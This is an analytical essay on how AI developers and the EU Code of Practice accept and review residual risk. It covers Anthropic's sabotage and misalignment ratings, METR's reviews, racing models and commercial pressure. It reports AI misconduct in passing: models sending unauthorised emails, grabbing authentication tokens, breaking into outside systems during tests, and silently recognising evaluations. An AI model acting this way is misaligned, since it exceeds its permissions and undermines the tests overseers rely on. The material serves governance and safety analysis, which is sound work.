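OpenAI's framework follows the EU's Code of Practice closely, but the Code is stricter in several places. For example, the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that sign it to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies. OpenAI promises only to decide every six months whether to update.

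The exceptions also differ. The Code's applies if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (including its tools and access) have all stayed the same, while OpenAI's mentions only capabilities. If further training made a model more deceptive but no better at any task, the Code would require a new report at the six-month mark, while OpenAI's exception would seem to apply. OpenAI might still have to act under its general promise if the deception undermined its reasons for accepting the risk.

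The Code also gives a longer list of grounds for an early update. These include a condition the company listed in advance coming true, a near miss, an incident with a similar model, and a development that makes the original tests look inaccurate. OpenAI mentions none of these, although its three examples don't rule them out.

If a company changes a model on purpose, it has to finish the new assessment and report before the change reaches the market. For other updates it has "a reasonable amount of time", and the model can stay on sale in the meantime. Each updated report needs a changelog, a version number and a date, and the AI Office must receive it within five business days.

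A new model can sometimes go on sale before the full report is ready. If the AI Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late. But it must hand over an interim version without delay. That version must include the reasons for accepting the risk, though the appendices can come later.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives little guidance on how to express the risk. A company may use a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, or a range of probabilities. Whichever it uses, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar past assessments were. It can do this only if it keeps its old ratings and compares them with what happened.

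### Anthropic's ratings since 2025

Anthropic has published enough ratings to try such a comparison. Since October 2025, it has repeatedly rated the risk that its models will cause serious harm by acting against their developers' intentions.

| Date | Model or report | Stated risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not completely negligible" | First rating |
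| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" | None |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Higher risk under the same label; less severe harms appear to count |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "very low" | None, after Anthropic corrected a mistake |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | "very low" | None |
| August 2026 | Second Risk Report | "low" | One step up, under a new category name |
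| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | "low" | None |

The rating for Opus 4 and 4.1 comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord. The report describes itself as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on. Anthropic (2025) based the rating mainly on moderate confidence that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. Anthropic didn't think these reasons were enough on their own, so it also examined specific ways sabotage might happen.

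Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 based its argument on three claims. The first was that experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trained this one, gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. The second was that tests of the model's behaviour found no such goals. The third was that the model could not undermine those tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The third claim is the most fragile because it becomes harder to defend as models become more capable.

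Anthropic accepted some known problems in Opus 4.6. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. In rare cases it sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and during internal trials it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which work like passwords. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later that February, organised its section on sabotage in much the same way.

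For Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that its monitoring and behavioural tests had improved since Opus 4.6, but that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks for a model at this level, but it thought they reflected a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models". This warning is close to an expiry condition on Anthropic's acceptance of the errors, since it implies that they shouldn't be accepted for more capable models.

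Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural tests, without writing the suspicion down. It appeared to do this more than Opus 4.6. This weakens the claim that a model can't undermine its own assessment.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, arguing that its tests would probably have detected a model with consistent harmful goals. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examines how reliable such tests are. It also offers a reason not to worry too much yet: models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the tests show. If so, the low rating depends less on the tests than on a general belief about what current models would do, and that belief will become harder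 to rely on as models improve.

The June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally gave the risk as "low" in its summary but "very low" in its detailed section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June and recorded the correction in a changelog. Without that entry, a reader who had saved the original summary might think that the rating rose in June, fell, and rose again in August.

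### What changed in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026 and raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, the earliest incident happened in April and nobody detected it for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

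When Anthropic rated Mythos 5 in June, it had not yet looked at the transcripts that would lead it to a different conclusion. The rating may have been a fair reading of what the company knew at the time.

It is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from the models and how much from the way Anthropic measures risk. The 2025 report was about actions that contribute to catastrophic outcomes. By April 2026 the wording had changed to "significantly harmful outcomes", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which seems to include lesser disasters. The risk category also changed, from "sabotage" in February to misalignment in high-stakes settings in August. A broader category can produce a higher rating even if no model has changed. Anthropic also acknowledged in August that the evidence could still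 plausibly support "very low", so the higher rating was partly a matter of judgement.

Anthropic also uses its Risk Reports to review earlier decisions, as it did in the August report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company missed for eleven months. Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though the new rating was still no higher than "low". The gap was probably already open when Anthropic wrote its February report, so anyone who relied on the February rating was probably relying in part on a safeguard that didn't fully work.

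### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to non-public material, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had claimed in the pilot report that its rating for Opus 4 and 4.1 would also hold for future models within a stated scope. Such an acceptance ends when a new model falls outside that scope, rather than on a set date.

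For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the report and listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. It also promised another review if the final public version contained changes that affected its opinion. Without these steps, a company could quote a favourable review of a text it had since rewritten.

In the March review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It found that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

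Anthropic couldn't have used those quiet weeks to justify releasing the model on 5 February, because they came after the release. Like NASA's safe flights before Challenger, they are also weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a major incident were 1% a year, five weeks would pass without one 99.9% of the time. If it were 5% a year, they would do so 99.5% of the time, so five quiet weeks can't show whether the risk is "very low" or "low".

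METR was more critical of the section of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This criticism is an undercutting defeater because it challenges the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false.

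The criticism seems to have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines discussed in its updated review. Such a revision may explain why ai.rud.is describes the August rating for automated research as "low" and unchanged, although METR had described the original February rating as "very low". The blog adds that Anthropic was less confident in this rating in August because its models had reached top scores on its best tests. Readers with only the latest version of each report can't reconstruct such changes without a changelog.

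### Other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind report whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a different measure from Anthropic's. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cyber in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in September. These ratings measure how much harm a model could help to cause without safeguards. Better safeguards don't lower them, so readers can't tell from the ratings whether the remaining risk rose or fell between the two releases.

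OpenAI compared Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same simulated office work. If it gives its next model the same work, readers can see whether that model tries to get around restrictions more often, even if OpenAI's overall description of the risk stays the same. However, a model can also improve its score by recognising that it is being tested.

An outside body may be better placed to compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which covered each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. If METR repeated the assessment with the same method, it would produce a series of reports that the developers had not written themselves.

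### How small risks add up

A developer that approves each release separately can accept a large total risk without ever deciding to. Suppose that each release carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe, that the risks are independent, and that the developer makes 12 releases. The chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11

If 12 releases each carry an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 11%. Someone who would approve a 1% risk might well refuse an 11% one, but nobody has to sign off on the combined risk. As with the doubts about a safety case, the total depends on how the risks are related. It could range from 1%, if one hidden flaw would make either all 12 releases fail or none, to 12%, if no two ever fail together.

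The total grows faster if the standard also slips. Suppose the developer compares each new model only with the previous one, and accepts it if it is no more than 10% riskier. After 12 such steps, the risk from a single model has grown by a factor of:

1.1^12 ≈ 3.1

If a model has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe and each successor's risk is a tenth higher than the last, the twelfth successor has a risk of about 3.1%, although nobody approved an increase of more than a tenth. The chance of at least one catastrophe among the 12 successors is about 21%, almost twice what it would be if the risk had stayed at 1%.

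Ratings in words can hide this kind of drift. Suppose a company used "very low" for any risk below 1 in 1,000. If one model's risk was 1 in 5,000 and each of the next 12 models was 10% riskier than the last, the final model's risk would be about 1 in 1,600. The company would still report a "very low" risk for all 13 models. Anthropic partly avoided this problem with Mythos Preview by adding that the risk was higher than before, but it didn't say how much higher.

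These figures are only illustrations. Nobody knows the true risk from a release, and new safeguards can lower it. Standards might also slip under policies that let a developer accept more risk because its rivals do.

### Does "similarly safe or safer" prevent drift?

The EU's Code lets a company do less work on a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small versions of a model together. If the company shows that the large version is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has lighter duties for those two. This adds little risk, because the small version can rarely do anything dangerous that the large one can't.

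To use the rule, a company needs a "safe reference model". As the text from the Future of Life Institute sets out, this model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment and had its Model Report sent to the AI Office. The company then has to show three things about the new model for each kind of risk:

- It foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
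- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant tests of capability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

The rule for reference models makes it hard to use the allowance for minor increases to build one small increase on another, because a new model can only be compared with one that went through the full assessment. Suppose that model B is 10% riskier than model A and skips part of the assessment because it is similar to A. If model C is 10% riskier than B, the company must still compare it with A, and C is 21% riskier than A. After twelve such increases the difference would be more than 200%, which is clearly material.

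Even if a company assesses every model in full, the level of risk it accepts can still drift upward, because each model it accepts can become a reference for the next. This is also the more realistic case, since the newest models are usually more capable than their predecessors and don't qualify for the exemption. Their only safeguard is the company's own definition of acceptable risk. The Code requires measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. But a company whose model reaches the top tier can add another above it if it can justify the change to the AI Office.

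Tests with a maximum score cause another problem, because A and its successor get equal scores if both solve every task, even if the successor is far more capable. Anthropic has already run out of useful tests of this kind in some areas. The Code requires state-of-the-art tests and a wide enough safety margin, so a company shouldn't rely on a test that is easy for both models. The AI Office would have to check that the company hadn't relied on one.

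If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference model or fully assess the dependent model, and six months is a long time if the flaw affects both models.

### Owner, evidence, expiry and reopening

NASA's records accepting the O-ring and foam risks failed because they lacked a clear owner, good evidence, a firm expiry date or conditions for reopening the decision. AI developers' newer documents cover all four to some extent.

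| | OpenAI's framework | EU Code | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Leadership accepts the risk; the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees it for the EU | Senior executives own the risk; a different executive monitors it | The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how a new model changes the analysis |
| Evidence | A written justification, informed by the Safety Advisory Group | A justification, test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test | A structured argument, parts of which METR has reviewed |
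| Expiry | A decision on updating every six months | An updated report every six months | A new report every three to six months |
| Reopening | When something materially undermines the justification | The same, with more examples | When capability advances greatly, or when a new model changes the analysis |

The Code has the most careful rules on ownership. The executive who owns a risk may also run research or product development, which would give them a reason to want the release, so the Code suggests that a different executive, with no responsibility for such work, monitor the risk. OpenAI's framework names companies, boards and committees, but doesn't require the record of an accepted risk to name the person who accepted it.

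The evidence is stronger than it was for the foam. The requirement to send random samples is especially useful because it keeps a company from choosing flattering examples. METR's reviews provide a similar check on Anthropic's arguments, although they have arrived weeks or months after the models were released.

All three arrangements are weakest in how they handle expiry. They require somebody to produce or consider a new document after a certain time, but a late document doesn't automatically take a model out of service. NASA's deadline for explaining the foam loss likewise passed without automatically stopping flights. OpenAI's rule that every agentic research job needs an approved safety case is a better example to follow. A company could apply a similar rule to accepted risks, so that employees would lose access to a model if nobody renewed the approval.

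Reopening conditions help only if someone checks whether they have been met. In April, Anthropic might have written: "Accepted by the Responsible Scaling Officer for three months. Reopen if a model reaches any outside system during a test." The condition would have been met that month, but nobody would have known until July. The entry would also have needed a line such as "The security team reads the records of every cyber test within a week."

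Anthropic connects its documents to one another. For instance, according to its contents page, the system card for Mythos Preview has a section on how the model changes the latest Risk Report's analysis of automated research. This is better than leaving readers to work out which parts of an old argument still apply.

### Higher risk or better measurement?

Anthropic's rating may have risen because the company became more honest and its tests improved, even if the underlying risk did not increase. thezvi (2026) argues for this reading of the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those the report describes, but hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. His opinion of the company therefore improved moderately, on the condition that it isn't silently leaving out the worst mistakes.

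Good evidence supports this defence. Anthropic found its cyber incidents by reviewing old transcripts, and revised its chemical and biological rating after discovering a gap that had existed for months. In both cases the danger existed before the rating changed. If outsiders punish a company for every higher rating, they also give it a reason to stop looking for problems.

But better measurement can't explain all of the increase in reported risk. In April, Anthropic said that its monitoring had improved and that Mythos Preview posed a higher risk than earlier models. It attributed the higher risk to the model, not to a change in how it measured risk. A company could separate the two effects by applying its newest methods to an older model. If the August method also rated Opus 4.6 "low", the method would explain the increase, but if the rating was still "very low", the increase would be due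 to the newer models.

If the defence is right that the risk was always "low" and Anthropic only learned this in August, the people who approved Mythos 5 in June accepted more risk than they thought. They might have made the same decision had they known the correct rating, but someone would need to ask them and record the answer.

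## Commercial and competitive pressure at AI developers

The executives who accept a model's residual risk also have to earn money and keep up with rivals. New models attract customers and investors, so a delay means lost sales. A rival's release can make a company's best model look old within weeks. Some developers also believe that the world is safer while a careful company leads, so to them falling behind is a safety problem too.

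Some of these pressures are easier for a company to resist than others. A company with plenty of cash can tolerate lower sales for a while, but it can't make its rivals wait. Money doesn't help against the belief that a careful company must lead, because people who hold that belief see delay as dangerous.

A rival's release can quickly change a company's schedule. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, found this "invigorating". He also said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

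The belief that a careful developer should lead the AI race is older than most of the companies in it. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, describes a "competitive safety thing" in Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Worry about the race has repeatedly added competitors to it. DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a safety lecture, OpenAI's founders wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough.

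Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) explained Anthropic's reasoning that leading on safety requires building advanced models. For example, researchers need a capable model to test whether safety training removes deception from one. This is a reasonable argument for having such a model in the laboratory, but a weaker one for selling it on a particular date, unless the sales fund the research. The argument is also hard for employees to dispute, because almost any release could help a careful developer stay ahead.

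### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to show how a race could lead sensible teams to take large risks. In their model, each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

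Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

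If two competing teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but one win in ten would be a disaster. Its chance of winning safely would be 0.55 × 0.9, or about 49.5%, slightly below the original 50%.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of half its capability. Team A chooses 0.75 and team B chooses 0.6. Team A wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% chance of disaster. The weaker team takes more risk because it knows it would otherwise probably lose.

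If both capabilities are public, the teams can respond to each other. With complete safety, A would score 0.5, and B could beat that by cutting its safety to 0.6. So A cuts its safety, B cuts again, and this continues until A's safety equals its capability lead of 0.3, which gives A a score of 1.2. B could match that score only by taking no precautions, and then a win would be a certain disaster, so B has no reason to cut further. A wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

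| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Risk in this race | Average risk over all possible capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | Half its capability | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead, up to 1 | 70% | 42% |

More information raises the risk here because a weak team learns that it needs to cut corners, and a strong team learns how close behind the weak team is. Public information can still be safer than private information when teams are less hostile and cutting corners gains them a lot, but having no information is never riskier than either.

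The risk also rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. With five teams instead of two, the average risk rises from 0% to 60% when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, and from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk with public capabilities from 42% to 23%. On these assumptions, a new company could make the race more dangerous by joining it, even if it was founded to be more careful than the others.

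The result about information is a problem for anyone who wants developers to publish more, because system cards and public test scores show every company how far ahead or behind it is. But the model only covers information about capability. If a company could see that its rival had spent two months on safeguards, it might feel safer doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

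The percentages describe the model, not any real company. The model has one race and one winner, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other several times since 2025. Any of their releases could cause harm, not only the winner's. Precautions also don't always slow a company down, since customers may prefer a model that doesn't delete their files.

### Would a shared disaster stop the race?

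*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that companies might keep racing however bad the possible disaster. Ordinarily, a company facing a serious and irreversible mistake gains by waiting. But when coming second carries a large penalty, waiting loses its value, and players in the paper's model deploy as if there were no risk, however large it is.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a company is sure its rival will release a dangerous model next month and that a disaster would hit both equally. If its own early release wouldn't change the chance of that disaster, its decision depends only on whether it would be first or second to release, however bad the disaster would be. The key assumption is that the rival won't wait. A company that thinks its restraint might persuade the rival to wait, or that two dangerous models are worse than one, has a reason to hold back.

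*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that a disaster harms all competitors equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, the race takes many rounds, and developers who skip safety procedures save money and move faster but bear the risk themselves. The length of the race then matters, because reckless developers have less time to suffer a disaster in a short one.

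*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in the racer's interest, because racers underestimate the dangers, overestimate the prize and make their opponents more likely to race too. It disputes the view that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. A government may be better placed than a company to act on these arguments, since it can bind all the developers in its territory at once.

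### What Anthropic told investors

Companies' written statements are the strongest evidence of whether pressure has changed any particular decision, which theory can't show. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public contains a good deal of this evidence.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports on an earlier draft of the filing. In that draft, Anthropic said that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. It described safety work as resource-intensive, with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. Anthropic also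 wrote that the market would reward safe and trustworthy systems, which is hard to reconcile with unclear returns unless the reward comes much later.

Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it gets them right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a further warning that AI-assisted research could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Yet the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds at this same research, using AI to build better AI.

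Lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because investors may sue over one that the company left out, so a warning doesn't show that management considers the risk likely. But the sentence about the cadence of releases describes how the business makes money, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy about $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel. Customers pay mainly for what they use, while many of Anthropic's costs are fixed, so slower growth would quickly hurt its finances. Growth slowed in the third quarter, to 45% over three months, and thezvi attributes much of this to a period in which Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. Anthropic was also in a race to go public. Washington Examiner's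 *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports analysts' argument that there might not be enough investor demand for two huge AI offerings at once.

On the other hand, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Outside shareholders won't be able to force faster releases by vote, because a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors could still sell their shares and lenders could charge more, but a company in this position can afford to delay a model. If it doesn't, fear of falling behind competitors is a more likely reason than fear of running out of money.

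### Weeks between releases

Public release dates make it possible to measure a developer's pace without relying on the company's own description. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with four other main models in between. The gaps between releases averaged 53 days, ranging from 28 days between GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 (5 March) to 77 days between GPT-5.5 (23 April) and GPT-5.6 (9 July), though OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. Anthropic moved at a similar pace, releasing Opus 5.5 about two months after Opus 5.

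A short gap between model releases doesn't prove that testing was short, because a company can test several models at once, as the word "overlapping" in Anthropic's prospectus implies. There is also an innocent explanation for the pace of releases. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that advances in reasoning let it unlock new abilities with less training than before, so better models were ready more often. It concluded that it needed automated tests that could keep up.

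But the gaps between releases do affect how many models safety staff must test at once. Suppose every model needed six months of testing, roughly what GPT-4 had before its release in 2023. With a new model every 77 days, two or three would be in testing at any time. With one every 28 days, there would be six or seven. The company would have to hire more testers, test faster or test less.

A fast schedule also leaves little time to learn from the previous model. Anthropic, for example, had already released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by the time it discovered the April break-in by one of its models.

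### What staff have described

David Robinson's account of OpenAI carries more weight than most because he saw so many launches. In three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He resigned in October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*).

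Robinson mainly criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots but didn't suit agents that act in the world. He wants the redundancy of a commercial airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash. According to the essay as quoted by thezvi, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who, as far as he knew, had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

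OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also cited its work with outside evaluators and its improved monitoring. OpenAI thus answered the charge that it never slows down, but said little about whether anyone there has run a safety system in an older industry. Joshua Achiam, whose time at OpenAI overlapped with Robinson's, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct".

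Others disagreed about iterative deployment itself. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regrets helping spread the term. He thinks companies should learn from use what they can't learn otherwise, but that releasing a model with known flaws speeds up shipping but not learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the practice had been a great success, and that if models have now become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have found that out through iterative deployment. Both could be right about different releases, so before signing off on one, it would be useful to ask what the company expects to learn from it that it couldn't learn from another month of testing.

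Two newspaper reports are more specific than Robinson about testing time, but they rely largely on unnamed sources. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff said the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team confirmed that the schedule had been tight, but said the team had completed the work.

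The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said it had taken two months to discover some of that model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

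The efficiency defence is plausible for some tests. Software can run thousands of hacking challenges overnight, which would once have taken people weeks. It can't shorten a study in which novices spend two months learning laboratory work, or the time a tester needs to become familiar with a new system. OpenAI could support this defence by running its faster tests on GPT-4 and checking whether they find the abilities that originally took two months to find.

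Other departing staff have given little detail. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, said in May 2024 that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Mrinank Sharma, the departing head of Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote in February 2026 of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). Neither remark identifies a test that someone skipped. The statements still deserve some weight, because they come from people at more than one company who gave up well-paid jobs. But resignation statements overrepresent critics, since people who are content with how their employer handles safety rarely resign to say so publicly.

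### Rules that depend on rivals

Some of the pressure is visible in the safety frameworks themselves. The 2025 Preparedness Framework covers what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements for that kind of ability, provided that it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and meets three conditions:

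- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless release by another developer raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can help. If anyone can download a model that explains how to build a weapon, a strict filter on ChatGPT does little to prevent misuse and mostly hinders chemists with legitimate questions. The conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and because OpenAI must make the change public, outsiders should learn of it.

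The third condition, that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, is weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could go down to 41% and still meet the condition. Other companies with the same rule could follow, so the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them. The condition on overall risk is a stricter limit, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met it. OpenAI might reasonably find that weakening its safeguards adds little risk while the rival's model is available, but the added risk would become large if a court or the rival itself then took that model off the market.

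A less conspicuous passage lets rivals affect ordinary decisions too. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this publicly, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a model passed on the quality of its own safeguards or because competitors' safeguards were poor.

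Anthropic went further in February 2026. In its new Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped its promise to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever other companies did. It would now delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors were advancing rapidly. According to the policy, if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

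This rule formalizes the belief that a careful developer should lead. The argument has some merit. If Anthropic had stopped in 2025, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would almost certainly have continued, and someone less interested in repairing security holes might have found the ones that Mythos found. There is also some value in openly withdrawing a promise that the company no longer expects to keep.

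Critics such as Nathan Calvin object to losing a promise that didn't depend on what anyone else did. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A rule that applies only to a company with a clear lead is also weakest when competition is fiercest, because two companies that are level can both go ahead, even if both think their models are dangerous.

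The racing model predicts the same behaviour. When teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a team with no lead takes no precautions. Anthropic's policy is much less extreme, since it keeps safeguards and Risk Reports in place in a close race. But it makes the decision to stop depend on the size of the lead, the feature of the race that Armstrong and colleagues found so dangerous.

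### Delays, and calls for everyone to slow down

Companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told WBOI that the leading developers were "locked in a race", but she thought OpenAI's delay was a good decision (*OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026).

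Company heads have also asked for help resisting this pressure. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that the industry must "pace the frontier". He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted that "Dario is right".

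Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The release didn't contradict what the company had said, because it had offered to do only one of the three things alone. According to thezvi, Anthropic takes the same position in its prospectus, where it agrees to admit evaluators but holds that anything more has to apply across the industry. This position makes sense in a race, where a company that slows down alone may lose its customers without making anyone safer. But holding it requires no sacrifice, and even a company with no intention of slowing down would like its competitors to do so.

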